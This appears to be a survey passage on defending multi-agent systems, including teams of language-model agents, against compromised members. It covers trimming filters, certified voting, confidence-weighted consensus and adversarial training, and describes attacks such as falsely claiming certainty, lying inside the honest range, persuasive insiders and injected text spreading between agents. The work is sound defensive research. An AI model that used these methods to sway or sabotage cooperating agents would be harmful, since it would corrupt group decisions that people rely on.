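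LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a different measure. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents within it, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. If liars can send different values to different neighbours, W-MSR works when the network of honest agents alone is (F + 1)-robust. To see why, let the two groups be the honest agents with the highest values and those with the lowest. Some agent in one of these groups then has at least F + 1 honest neighbours outside its group. Their values are all on the same side of its own, and it can discard only F of them, so its value moves towards those that remain. In a complete graph, this condition reduces to the generals' bound of at least 3F + 1 agents.

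Lamport and colleagues warned that informal arguments about such algorithms are especially prone to error. The proof for W-MSR is a mild example. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) reports that rewriting it for a computer to check revealed imprecise wording in the main theorem and several missing pieces in the proof.

### Agreement is not truth

W-MSR guarantees that the honest agents converge on one value within the range of their starting values. If the true value is 15 and they started at 8, 10 and 12, they will agree on a wrong value. LeBlanc and colleagues consider the guarantee reasonable when any value in that range is acceptable, as when many working sensors measure the same thing. Lamport and colleagues make a similar point about a faulty radar, where an agreement algorithm can make every computer use the same reading but can't make that reading meaningful.

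Trimming can even make a group less accurate, because it discards outlying values whether or not they are correct. Suppose four honest agents guess 10, while a fifth has read the correct figure, 30, in a document that the others haven't seen. With F = 1, the four discard 30, and the fifth moves to 15 in the first round and then closer to 10 in later rounds.

Language-model agents pose a further problem because free text can't be sorted like numbers, so a system can't discard the highest and lowest of four legal opinions. Majority voting doesn't require sorting, but it does require answers that match. Wording is an unreliable test of whether they do, because two correct answers may share few words, while two contracts that differ only by a "not" mean opposite things. Designers have to compare something else, such as the actions that the messages lead to, a number that the agents must agree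 on, or a score for each answer.

### Voting over subsets of messages

In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) adapted an earlier defence for image classifiers to teams trained by reinforcement learning. During training, each agent acts on a random selection of k of the messages it receives. After training, the agent works out what it would do for every possible selection of k messages and takes the most common action, or the median if the action is a number such as an acceleration.

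In a team of nine, each agent receives eight messages. Suppose two are false. The eight messages form 28 pairs, and 15 of those pairs contain no false message. Since these are more than half, the median action lies within the range of actions computed from honest pairs, whatever the attackers send. Groups of three would not guarantee this, because only 20 of the 56 possible groups contain no false message.

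For choices such as which way to move, the two false messages can affect at most 13 of the 28 pairs, so any action with 14 or more votes has the support of at least one honest pair. The agent can check the count at every step. The method is "certified" because this guarantee holds for every possible attack, including one designed with full knowledge of the defence. It covers up to C false messages, where C is less than half of those received, though the agent may have to use a smaller k as C grows.

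Like W-MSR, the method offers only a limited guarantee. Sun and colleagues point out that if some honest messages suggest driving at 40 mph and others at 50, then 45 is also safe, but if some suggest passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the median may be straight ahead. The method also relies on honest messages overlapping. If only one agent has seen a hazard, its warning appears in 7 of the 28 pairs and will probably lose the vote. A larger k lets each vote draw on more information but makes it more likely to include a false message.

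Sun and colleagues tested the defense on a team of nine agents that gathers food and a team of ten distributors that manage stock. The tests were demanding because one of the attackers was trained by reinforcement learning to do the most harm to its victim. With one or two false messages, the defended agents earned about as much reward as with none. With three, which is more than the guarantee covers, they still did much better than undefended agents. Under the strongest attacks, undefended agents sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored all messages.

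Evaluating 28 pairs at every step takes little compute for a small policy network, but a language-model agent would need 28 model calls for each decision. Sun and colleagues also tested a version that samples only some of the pairs. In the food task, this version was far more robust than having no defence, even with a single random pair, but sampling makes the guarantee probabilistic rather than certain.

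### Language models that have to agree on a number

In hundreds of simulations reported in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of language models often failed to agree on a number even without an attacker, although they had no stake in which number they chose. Agreement became rarer as groups grew, and rarer still when a few attackers joined. Most failures were stalls and timeouts, and agents rarely agreed on a subtly corrupted value.

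Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether trimming would help. Fifteen honest agents, all running the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, seeing only the proposals from the previous round. Some attackers were prompted to pull the group upwards and others downwards. The filter sorted the proposals, removed as many from each end as there were attackers, and passed the rest to the model, which chose its next number.

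The classical bound allows up to seven attackers alongside fifteen honest agents. Without the filter, groups often failed to agree with far fewer, even though the honest agents' prompt told them to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. With the filter, they agreed nearly every time, including when the number of attackers exceeded the bound. In practice, a designer won't know the number of attackers, so Anand and Pappas also ran ten trials per setting in which the filter always assumed six:

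| Actual number of attackers | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The first row suggests that much of the filter's benefit has little to do with attackers. In a complete graph, every agent trims the same list, so all the models receive the same narrow set of numbers and converge more easily. On a second graph, where some pairs of agents were not linked, the agents already agreed in most runs without the filter, so it added little.

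The attackers were also nearly ideal targets for trimming, because they pushed towards the extremes, didn't know about the filter, and sent everyone the same number. They never told different agents different lies, the tactic that makes the generals' problem hard. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker proposing values inside the honest range could evade the filter, much as the liar who reports 8 does better than the one who reports 0. The classical proofs don't carry over either, because they assume that each agent computes a fixed function of the values left after trimming, and a language model can answer with any number.

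### Weighting answers by confidence

Most groups of language models have to agree on an answer to a question, and the possible answers rarely have a natural order. CP-WBFT, the voting scheme introduced in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, compares answers by how confident each agent is, which it measures with one of two "probes". The first is a prompt for the agent to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The second is a small classifier, trained on right and wrong answers, that estimates whether an answer is correct from the model's internal activations as the model writes it. The classifier was right on 84% to 95% of test cases, depending on the model and task.

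Each agent then adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

In the main test, six of the seven agents counted as Byzantine. With the activation probe, the group answered every question correctly in every topology. With stated confidence instead of the probe, the group in a complete graph correctly answered 90% of the mathematics questions but only 30% of the questions about safe and unsafe requests.

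This doesn't break the classical bound, because the six were weaker models, not agents giving deliberately wrong answers. They were models such as GPT-3.5-turbo, placed alongside an honest GPT-4o-mini, and each task consisted of ten questions chosen because strong models tend to get them right and weak ones wrong. The same is true of the seven-agent groups that withstood six "malicious" members on grade-school mathematics. The results show that confidence can be used to pick out one competent agent among six less competent ones, which is useful but isn't protection against an attacker.

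An attacker can claim to be certain. If two honest agents answer 12 with confidence 0.8 and 0.9, and an attacker answers 15 with confidence 1, both honest agents switch to 15. Ten honest agents with the same doubts would switch too, so adding agents doesn't help. The activation probe is harder to fool, because an agent doesn't report its own activations. But it requires an operator who runs all the models on trusted machines. Its classifier was also trained on honest mistakes, and a model that knows the right answer but deliberately gives a wrong one may have quite different activations.

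### Scoring by the receiving agent

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* proposes Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which the receiving agent does the scoring, so a sender gains nothing by claiming to be certain. Each agent answers the question, rates its own answer from 0 to 1, and then rates its neighbours' answers. It discards the lowest-rated answers, up to F of them and only if they score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. With F = 2, an agent that rates its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 discards the last two. SAC resembles W-MSR but trims only at the bottom, since a high score is no reason for suspicion.

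All this checking is expensive. Seven agents that each answer once make seven model calls, but with six rounds of SAC they make 91.

The published tests used groups of seven in which the attackers replayed a weak model's answers and claimed full confidence. There was one attacker in the first three tests below and three in the last, a mathematics competition. The figures are the accuracy of the strong honest agents in a complete graph, before and after communication:

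| Task and strong model | With CP-WBFT | With SAC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions, GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| HMMT 2025 competition, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

SAC limits the damage that false confidence does under CP-WBFT. But in three of the four tests, the strong agents would have done slightly better without reading each other's messages. On the competition problems, GPT-5.6 Sol started with a perfect score, so the exchange could only lower it. The weaker honest agents gained more from the exchange, rising from 26% to 34% on the hard mathematics problems and from 42% to 55% on MATH-500.

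SAC also requires the whole network, liars included, to be (F + 1)-robust, but it guarantees less than W-MSR does. A complete graph of seven agents meets this requirement for F = 3, while the classical bound would require ten agents for three liars. SAC can work with fewer because it guarantees only that an honest agent keeps no answer that it rates below all the honest agents' answers. The honest agents may still disagree or be wrong. If an honest agent rates the lies above the truth, it may discard its honest neighbours and keep the liars. In a group of seven with three liars, each honest agent has three honest neighbours, so with F = 3 it could lose all of them.

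Another option is to have separate agents score the answers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* proposes DecentLLMs, in which worker agents write answers in parallel and evaluator agents score all of them. The system combines the scores by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the submitted scores. A dishonest minority can't move this point far. In earlier designs, agents voted on one leader's answer at a time, so several compromised leaders in a row could delay the group. DecentLLMs has no leader, but it needs a majority of honest evaluators. If the honest evaluators all make the same mistake, the median doesn't correct it.

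Both designs depend on accurate scoring. Under SAC, an overconfident agent can rate its own mistake above its neighbours' correct answers and discard those answers. The attackers in these tests replayed a weak model's mistakes, whereas a skilled liar would aim for answers that score well. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuasion from Within* that W-MSR, CP-WBFT and SAC at best partly reduced the harm done by an insider trained to persuade.

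## Adversarial training in reinforcement-learning teams

In adversarial training, designers put a compromised agent in the team so that the honest agents learn to do the job in spite of it. They may learn, for instance, to keep a second helper within reach or to stop waiting for a signal that never comes. Unlike trimming and voting, this method doesn't require several agents to have the same information.

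The method suits teams that learn their policies from a shared reward, like the warehouse robots in the first section. Researchers test it mostly in simulated games, where a team can easily practise for millions of steps.

### The max-min objective

Let π stand for the honest agents' policies and π̂ for the compromised agent's policy. The team's goal is then

max over π, min over π̂, of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

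where rₜ is the shared reward at step t, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For any given π, the attacker chooses the π̂ that leaves the team with the lowest total. The team chooses the π whose lowest total is highest.

Suppose one set of policies earns 100 when every agent is honest and 10 under its worst attacker, while a second set earns 80 and 60 in the same two cases. The second set scores higher under the formula. But most teams are honest most of the time, so designers often average over the cases, including the one where no agent is compromised. On that average, the first set earns more if an attacker is present less than about 29% of the time.

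A designer can't try every possible π̂, but searching for a harmful one is a familiar problem. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, point out that once the honest policies are frozen, they are simply part of the attacker's environment. The attacker can therefore learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the sign of the reward reversed. The basic training loop has four steps:

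1. Choose which agent, if any, is compromised.
2. Hold the honest agents' policies fixed and train the compromised agent to lower the team's reward.
3. Hold the compromised agent's policy fixed and train the honest agents to raise the reward in its presence.
4. Go back to the first step, so that the attacker can look for weaknesses in the new policies.

When both sides keep learning in this way, this is called co-evolution. The training threat set is the set of attacks, attacker positions and system settings that co-evolution covers.

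The formula takes the minimum over every policy an attacker could follow, but the training loop covers only the policies that the simulated attacker discovers. A trained team therefore has no guarantee like the one that comes with voting over subsets of messages. Its robustness has to be measured, and testing with a weak attacker can make the team look more robust than it is.

### When every teammate counts as hostile

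In M3DDPG, an early method from 2019, each agent trained on the assumption that all its teammates would simultaneously shift their actions in the most harmful direction, by up to a fixed amount.

Assuming that a teammate is hostile discourages cooperation, which always involves some risk. Suppose a robot can either go to a heavy crate, which earns 10 if a teammate helps lift it and nothing otherwise, or carry a small parcel alone, which earns 3. If the robot assumes that its teammate is hostile, it should always carry the parcel. But if the teammate is compromised only 10% of the time, going to the crate earns 9 on average. The parcel is the better choice only when the chance of compromise exceeds 70%.

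M3DDPG's budget can weaken the assumption, but Li and colleagues had trouble finding a useful setting. With a large budget, the agents never learned fully cooperative tasks. With the largest budget that still allowed full cooperation, a compromised agent could easily mislead them. In one simulated battle, the compromised agent moved away from the fight and drew two honest agents after it, leaving one agent to face three enemies. The comparison is a little unfair to M3DDPG because its designers built it for continuous actions, such as steering angles, and Li and colleagues had to adapt it to games in which an agent picks from a short list of moves.

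### Beliefs about hidden types

The robot at the crate would do better still if it could tell whether its teammate was compromised. Li and colleagues base a training method on this idea. They treat the team's task as a Bayesian game, in which players don't know some fact about each other and reason about it with probabilities. Here the unknown fact is each agent's type, 0 for an honest agent and 1 for a compromised one. Types are assigned at random at the start of a run, and the attacker's action replaces the honest one whenever a compromised agent is due to act.

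Write θ for the full list of types, p(θ) for the probability of that list before the run, and V(θ) for the team's expected total reward when θ is true. A policy based on prior beliefs solves

max over π of the average of [min over π̂ of V(θ)], weighted by p(θ).

Li and colleagues call this solution *ex ante*, meaning "beforehand". They prefer an *ex interim* solution, which replaces p(θ) with p(θ | H), the probability of θ given the agent's own history H of observations and actions. The agent can then cooperate closely with teammates that seem honest and guard against one that doesn't.

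Bayes' rule supplies the new probability. Suppose the robot starts with a 10% belief that its teammate is compromised. It then sees an action that a compromised agent would take with probability 0.8 and an honest one with probability 0.05. The updated probability is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64.

Despite this jump, the robot should still go to the crate, because the expected reward there is 0.36 × 10 = 3.6, slightly more than the 3 it would earn from the parcel. A second suspicious action raises the probability to about 0.97. The crate's expected reward then falls to about 0.3, so the robot should take the parcel. A robot that never updated its beliefs would keep going to the crate and earn nothing for the rest of the run.

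The update's accuracy depends on the robot's model of how attackers behave. After one suspicious action, two ordinary ones bring the probability down to about 0.07, which is below where it started. An attacker could therefore take the suspicious action a third of the time, nearly seven times as often as an honest agent, and the robot's estimate of the probability that it is an attacker would tend to keep falling. This happens because the model assumes that an attacker misbehaves 80% of the time. The error is a good reason to train beliefs against an attacker that keeps changing its behavior.

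A deployed agent can't apply Bayes' rule exactly, because it would need to know its teammates' policies. Li and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate each teammate's type from the agent's own history. The simulator assigns the types, so the correct answers are available during training. The policy takes the estimate as an input, so the agent can respond to a teammate that seems compromised without a separate detector having to flag it.

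#### Two learning speeds

If the attacker and defenders learn at the same speed, each is always adapting to an opponent that has already changed. Li and colleagues use a two-timescale algorithm in which the attacker learns faster. The defenders are almost stationary by comparison, so the attacker stays close to its most harmful policy. The proof that this process converges with probability 1 relies on strong assumptions, including that a stable equilibrium exists and that training visits every combination of situation, action and type infinitely often.

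Giving the attacker a much higher learning rate made training unstable, so Li and colleagues instead made it learn faster by updating it more often than the defenders. The defenders learned only in every tenth round of training in the simplest game, and in every fifth round in the two larger games. Half of the training runs had no attacker, and in the rest each agent was equally likely to be the compromised one.

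The theory also shows that the best policies may have to be random, because an attacker can exploit an agent whose next move is predictable. In the simplest game, two agents play 100 rounds and must choose the same action in one situation and different actions in another. When the partner is hostile, an agent that chooses at random still succeeds in about half the rounds, and 50 is the highest reward an honest agent can secure under attack.

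Li and colleagues prove that, as the length of a run approaches infinity, the policy that updates its beliefs does at least as well as the one that doesn't, because the beliefs eventually converge on the truth. Real runs are short, though, and an attacker may do its damage before the beliefs converge. If an attacker behaves exactly like an honest agent until the decisive moment, its earlier actions provide no evidence for updating the beliefs with Bayes' rule.

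#### Tests

The second game in the experiments was Level-Based Foraging, in which four agents on a grid must combine their strength to collect food. The third was a battle in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of tests based on the video game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one soldier. Four soldiers faced three enemies, but one of the four was compromised, so the fight was effectively three against three.

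Li and colleagues tested each trained team against adaptive attackers. They froze the team and then trained a new attacker specifically against it, for every position in the team and each of five training runs. Their method came close to the best reward achievable under attack in all three games, and matched a version of itself that was given the true types. When all agents were honest, it did about as well as MAPPO, the standard training method it builds on. Averaged over a wider range of attacks, including random actions and distorted observations, it beat the other methods by 5.8% in the simplest game, 5.9% in the food game and 25.5% in StarCraft.

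In the version without beliefs, the compromised soldier advanced as if to help, and two wounded soldiers fell back to let it take over. It never did so, and a third, weaker soldier died. In the version with beliefs, wounded soldiers retreated while a healthy, honest one moved up to shield them, and the group concentrated its fire on one enemy at a time.

It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from beliefs. In the published settings, the belief network has memory of earlier steps but the network that chooses actions does not, so the version without beliefs also lacked memory. An agent with memory could in principle learn to react to suspicious behaviour without estimating a type, so a fairer comparison would give both versions a memory.

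The attacker was also quite restricted. It couldn't shoot its teammates, and Li and colleagues switched off collisions in the food game so that it couldn't block their way. It could only withhold help and mislead, whereas a compromised warehouse robot might well block an aisle. There was never more than one attacker, and it stayed the same agent throughout a run. Li and colleagues describe allowing several attackers as a straightforward extension, but in a team of ten this would raise the number of possible type lists from 11 to 1,024, a drawback that a later section examines.

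### Attacks on messages

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that act normally and harm the team only through their messages. The agents exchange lists of numbers whose meaning they have learned for themselves. The attacker is a neural network that changes the numbers in a compromised agent's outgoing message. Its reward rises as the team's reward falls, and it is penalized for large changes, which would be easier to notice.

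Random changes to messages did little harm, but changes made by a trained attacker did a lot. In a game where three predators must cooperate to catch prey, the trained attacker cut the team's reward by 40% in one version and 33% in another. The defence is a message filter. A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a reconstructor tries to restore suspicious messages to what the sender would originally have said. The reconstructor is also trained to leave honest messages unchanged, so a false alarm does little damage. In a traffic game, cars succeeded in 99.9% of runs without an attack, 87.2% with one, and 96.4% with both an attack and the filter.

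Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and trained the attacker again. In the predator game, the reward fell by about 30% in the first version and 20% in the second, so the retrained attacker restored more than half of the damage that the filter had prevented. The filter had learned to undo the original attacker's changes but not the different ones that the retrained attacker made.

Training a new filter against the new attacker may not help, because the attacker can switch attacks each time the team retrains. Suppose there are two attacks and two filters, each suited to one attack, and the team earns 10 when the filter suits the attack and 4 when it doesn't. A team that trains its filter only against the latest attack earns 4 once the attacker switches. A team that chooses between the two filters at random, with equal probability, earns 7 on average against either attack.

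Xue and colleagues' full method, ℜ-MACRL, applies this idea to a growing collection of attackers and filters. In each round, it does the following:

1. It tests every attacker against every filter and records the team's average reward.
2. It calculates the best mixture for each side, meaning the probabilities with which to use each attacker or filter so that neither side could gain by changing its own.
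3. It trains a new attacker against the mixture of filters and a new filter against the mixture of attackers.
4. It adds both to the collection, and stops when the newcomers bring no improvement.

The resulting mixture of filters beat a single filter in all six main comparisons, by 2% to 11%. With two attackers in a team of four, it also beat the single filter, by 2% in one battle and 8% in the other. These are rather small gains for so much extra training. The comparisons also measure expected reward in the game between the two sides, a milder test than the one the single filter failed, in which a new attacker trains against a frozen defence. In 2026, Standen and colleagues still described attacks that alter messages between agents as a nascent research topic.

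### Attacks that move from agent to agent

Work from 2025 and 2026 has undermined the idea that training against one compromised agent at a time is enough. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a team trained this way learns to rescue the affected agent, and that an attacker can exploit the rescue. Their attack first overrides the action of one randomly chosen agent. For the next three steps, it overrides the actions of the agents that would respond most strongly, such as a medic that moves to heal the first victim.

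The attacker finds these helpers using the team's own estimates of each action's value. It calculates how the first attack would change those estimates for every other agent and picks the agents whose preferences would change most. A second model predicts how the run will unfold, so the attacker can begin when the loss will be greatest.

The matching defense, WALL, trains the team against these attacks. Lee, Hwang and colleagues compared it with earlier methods in six StarCraft battles. All the methods used QMIX, a standard way of training a team on a shared reward. The table gives the average percentage of battles won. The single-agent attacks in the fourth column come from a varied set of attackers that each override one agent at a time.

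| Attacks during training | No attack | Random attacks | Single-agent attacks | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain QMIX) | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| One attacker that adapts to the team (RARL) | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| Several such attackers (RAP) | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| Varied single-agent attackers (ROMANCE) | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
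| Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Teams trained with ROMANCE won 87.5% of battles against the kind of attack they had trained on but only 59.1% against Wolfpack. Teams trained against random attacks, the simplest method, did slightly better against Wolfpack than teams trained with any of the more elaborate earlier methods. Teams trained with WALL did best in every column, including against the single-agent attacks that ROMANCE had used in training, and the training did not reduce their performance when there was no attack.

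The averages hide large differences between battles. Wolfpack cut plain QMIX's win rate from 97.6% to 11.4% in a battle with eight marines on each side, but only from 99.2% to 84.4% in one between three units of one kind and three of another. The attack is presumably most harmful where winning depends on units covering for each other.

Teams trained with WALL were soon outperformed. A year later, members of the same group published *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a different attack that aims to stop agents from influencing each other. The method divides the team at random into two groups and measures the link between them by mutual information, which is how much knowing one group's behaviour reduces uncertainty about the other's. If two robots turn left or right at random but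 always turn the same way, knowing one robot's turn reveals the other's, and the mutual information is one bit. If one of them parks whatever the other does, its behaviour reveals nothing about the other's, and the mutual information is zero.

The attack reduces this quantity in two ways. It blanks out the parts of each agent's observations that reveal the most about the other group, and it sometimes replaces the smaller group's actions with those least connected to what the larger group is doing. In StarCraft, the affected soldiers usually retreat. Earlier attacks chose the action that was worst by the team's own estimates, but QMIX's estimates are unreliable for actions the team rarely takes. Soldiers under those attacks often just moved back and forth.

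Teams trained with WALL often did well against Wolfpack, but their win rates dropped sharply under the new attack. Teams trained against the new attack with a method called IBAL held up better than teams trained with earlier methods against every kind of attack in the comparison. When an attack drove the medic away, for example, wounded soldiers went to the medic for treatment and then returned to the fight. IBAL teams also coped better when one or two soldiers were missing. WALL, the group's 2025 defence, therefore failed against the same group's 2026 attack, and nothing suggests that IBAL will be the last defence in the series. A later section discusses why robustness so often fails to transfer.

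Wolfpack and the interaction-breaking attack both affect several agents in one run, and Wolfpack also moves between victims. Li and colleagues left out these cases. But neither attack includes a lasting insider that builds trust and then abuses it. Both override actions or hide observations, often for only a few steps, so an honest agent gains little by working out who is compromised. Neither WALL nor IBAL was compared with the Bayesian method. It remains unknown whether a team trained with WALL or IBAL would withstand such an insider, or whether agents that update their beliefs would withstand an attack that changes victims faster than they can update.

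### How strong the training attacker should be

Training against the strongest possible attacker, which the max-min formula seems to require, often produces less robust teams than training against a weaker one. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that choosing Wolfpack's first victim at random generally produced more robust teams than choosing the most damaging victim, because the team saw more varied situations. In the battle with eight marines, spreading the attack to three helpers worked better than spreading it to four, which disrupted the team so much that its learning deteriorated. Training also produced worse teams when the attacker always struck at the most critical moments than when it sometimes struck at other times.

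Lee, Kang and colleagues therefore raise the chance of an attack on the agents' actions gradually, and only when the team is winning often enough. They also never place more than half of the team in the smaller group. A team that loses whatever it does gets no signal about which behaviour is better, and M3DDPG failed for much the same reason when its budget was large. Successful methods thus depart from the literal formula by training for a bad case that the team can survive rather than the worst one.

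*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) addresses the related problem of self-sabotage. In a cooperative task, an adversary that tries to lower the shared reward can wreck the task for everyone, itself included. The paper proposes a way to prevent this in any form of adversarial training. That makes sense for agents that must learn to work with unfamiliar but well-meaning partners. But a team that expects a compromised member needs to withstand sabotage, so its training still has to include sabotage, at a strength the team can learn from.

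The kind of attack used in training also has to match the threat the team will face. Lee, Kang and colleagues compared three ways of interfering with observations, then tested the teams with one soldier disabled. In the battle with eight marines, teams trained with blanked-out observations won 88.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% for random noise and 38.5% for small distortions calculated to mislead. They conclude that removing information is the more effective way to train. But a disabled soldier also means missing information, so the test resembles the training that scored highest. A test with a teammate that gave false information might well have ranked the three differently.

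Studies agree less on whether a team needs many training attackers or just one that keeps learning. RAP, which uses several adaptive attackers, did better than RARL, which uses one, in every column of the StarCraft table, though the results varied widely between training runs. Xue and colleagues' gains from a growing collection of attackers also suggest that using several helps. *Learning to Contest* (2026) found no such benefit in teams of six, where the danger was a free-rider that took more than its share of the rewards. It measured how much the free-rider could gain, on a scale where 1.0 means no advantage. Scores were about 1.2 to 1.5 after training against one learning free-rider, a population of four, or a larger managed pool (a league), and 1.8 to 2.2 after training against a free-rider with fixed behaviour.

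This result may not carry over to sabotage. A free-rider needs the others to keep producing something worth taking, which limits what it can do. In *Learning to Contest*, a lone free-rider was the hardest case, and groups of them gained almost nothing because too little cooperation remained to exploit. Saboteurs don't have this limit, since they lose nothing when the team fails. Among the cars that share sensor data, the harm grew with each attacker added. A team that faces sabotage therefore has more kinds of attack to prepare for, and probably benefits more from training against varied attackers.

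## Adversarial training of language-model agents

A saboteur can mislead language-model agents with false arguments that look like helpful corrections. Training agents to resist these arguments may also teach them to ignore real corrections. Stengel-Eskin (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, argues that models should accept persuasion that improves their answers as well as resist harmful persuasion.

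### Resisting persuasion and accepting correction

Suppose an agent working alone would get a share p of its questions right. In discussion, the group talks it out of a share a of those right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones. Its final accuracy is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)c

An agent with p = 70% gives the right initial answer 70% of the time. Among honest teammates, it might abandon 5% of its right answers and correct 40% of its wrong ones, which would raise its accuracy to 78.5%. With a persuasive attacker in the group, it might abandon 50% and correct 10%, which would lower its accuracy to 38%. If training made the agent so stubborn that it never changed its answers, it would score 70% in both groups. That would be a gain of 32 points under attack and a loss of 8.5 points among honest teammates, and the loss would show up only in a test among honest teammates.

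A good training method makes an agent less likely to accept an attacker's wrong answers without making it less likely to accept a teammate's correct ones. Measuring the latter requires cases where the agent is wrong and a teammate is right, and a test built around an attacker may contain very few of them.

Language changes the training itself in two more ways. First, a language model's move is a whole response, and random variation rarely produces a convincing attack. Simulated attackers therefore need a better starting point than they do with a robot, which has so few moves that they can find the harmful ones by trial and error. Second, text has to be judged harmful or harmless, whereas a game computes its own rewards. The judge is usually another model, and the agents learn from its mistakes as well as its correct verdicts.

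### Co-evolution

*Evo-MARL* applied a simple form of co-evolution to language models. Three agents in a chain analyse a problem, solve it and check the answer. The attacker is a pool of prompts. A program varies and recombines them at random, and keeps those that most often get the group to produce harmful output. In each training run, the program inserts attack text into the responses of one randomly chosen agent and every agent after it. The defenders share one set of weights. They earn 1 point for a safe final answer and another 0.5 for a correct one, with penalties for unsafe or wrong answers.

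The program reinserts the attack text at every stage, so an agent that removes it does not protect the agents further down the chain. The training therefore teaches each agent to resist an attack but gives the group little practice at stopping one from spreading.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, training modestly reduced the attack success rate, from 69% to 48% in groups built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 76% to 68% in groups built on a 3-billion-parameter model. These figures cover only cases in which the first agent had already given in. An untrained group built on a 7-billion-parameter model had a rate of 36%, lower than either trained group.

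#### Attackers that learn

In AdvEvo-MARL, Pan and colleagues replaced the pool of prompts with attackers that are language models and learn during training. Defenders learn nothing from attacks that always fail, so Pan and colleagues first trained the attackers to imitate about 4,000 examples of known attack prompts. The opposite problem occurred in StarCraft, where the attacker was too strong for the team to learn anything.

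After the warm-up, the attackers rewrite attack prompts while the defenders try to solve mathematics problems and resist the attacks. The attackers earn a reward when the group's final output is harmful. A defender gains or loses points for safety and for solving the task, and Pan and colleagues change the weights halfway through. Safety counts for 1 point and the task for 0.5 in the first half, and the second half reverses them. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, the rewards are:

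| Defender's result | First half of training | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and correct | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safe but wrong, or a refusal | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unsafe but correct | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe and wrong | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The reversal discourages agents from learning to refuse everything, but late in training, an agent that solves the problem while producing something unsafe receives a higher reward than one that refuses.

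The reward depends on each agent's own response as well as the group's final answer. If it depended only on the final answer, an agent that wrote something harmful would receive the full reward whenever a teammate corrected it.

Training also needs a baseline for judging whether a reward was good or bad. Pan and colleagues use the average reward of the agents on the same side in the same run. If three defenders earn 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, the average is 0.83. Training then makes the first two agents' responses more likely, with a weight of 0.67 each, and the third agent's less likely, with a weight of 1.33.

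As written, though, the formula gives no correction when three defenders all fail in the same way, because each one's reward equals the average. An attack that spreads through the whole group would often cause such failures. The baseline still seems to help in practice. Without it, training was less stable, and the defenders' responses became about 13% shorter over the last 50 steps. Pan and colleagues interpret the shorter responses as agents reducing their risk by saying less.

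#### Results in three topologies

Pan and colleagues tested groups of three agents built on Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The agents formed a chain, a complete graph or a tree, in which two agents exchange messages and a third writes the final answer. The test attacks altered one agent's role description, inserted harmful text into messages, or tampered with the user's instructions. All of them came from existing methods and prompt collections, so the tests did not include an attacker that had adapted to the trained groups.

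The next table shows the 7-billion-parameter groups when the attacker inserted text into messages about competition mathematics:

| Topology | Attack success, untrained | Attack success, trained | Contagion, untrained | Contagion, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 13.3% | 0% | 15.0% | 1.1% |
| Tree | 31.7% | 1.7% | 22.5% | 3.9% |
| Complete graph | 33.3% | 3.3% | 67.8% | 45.2% |

Training worked well in the chain and the tree. In the complete graph, the final answer was nearly always safe, but the contagion rate was 45.2%, meaning that an average of 1.4 of the three agents behaved unsafely at some point in a run. In the same test, the smaller model had a wider gap between attack success (6.7%) and contagion (50.4%).

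These groups often went wrong and then recovered before answering. That may be good enough when only the final text matters, but if the agents have tools, one may send an email or delete a file before the group recovers. The complete graph probably does worst on contagion because every agent receives messages from all the others, so each has more chances to make an error, and a single error is enough to count as contagion.

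The type of attack also mattered. When the attacker altered a role description instead, training cut contagion in the complete graph from 43.1% to 2.6%.

The paper's main claim, that attack success stayed below 20%, holds in all 42 tests of trained groups, with a maximum of 17.7%. Two other claims don't match its results table. The text says contagion stayed below 35% in every setting, but it exceeded 35% in six of the 42 tests, five of them in complete graphs. The abstract gives 38.33% as the highest attack success rate among the comparison groups, but one untrained group reached 42.57%.

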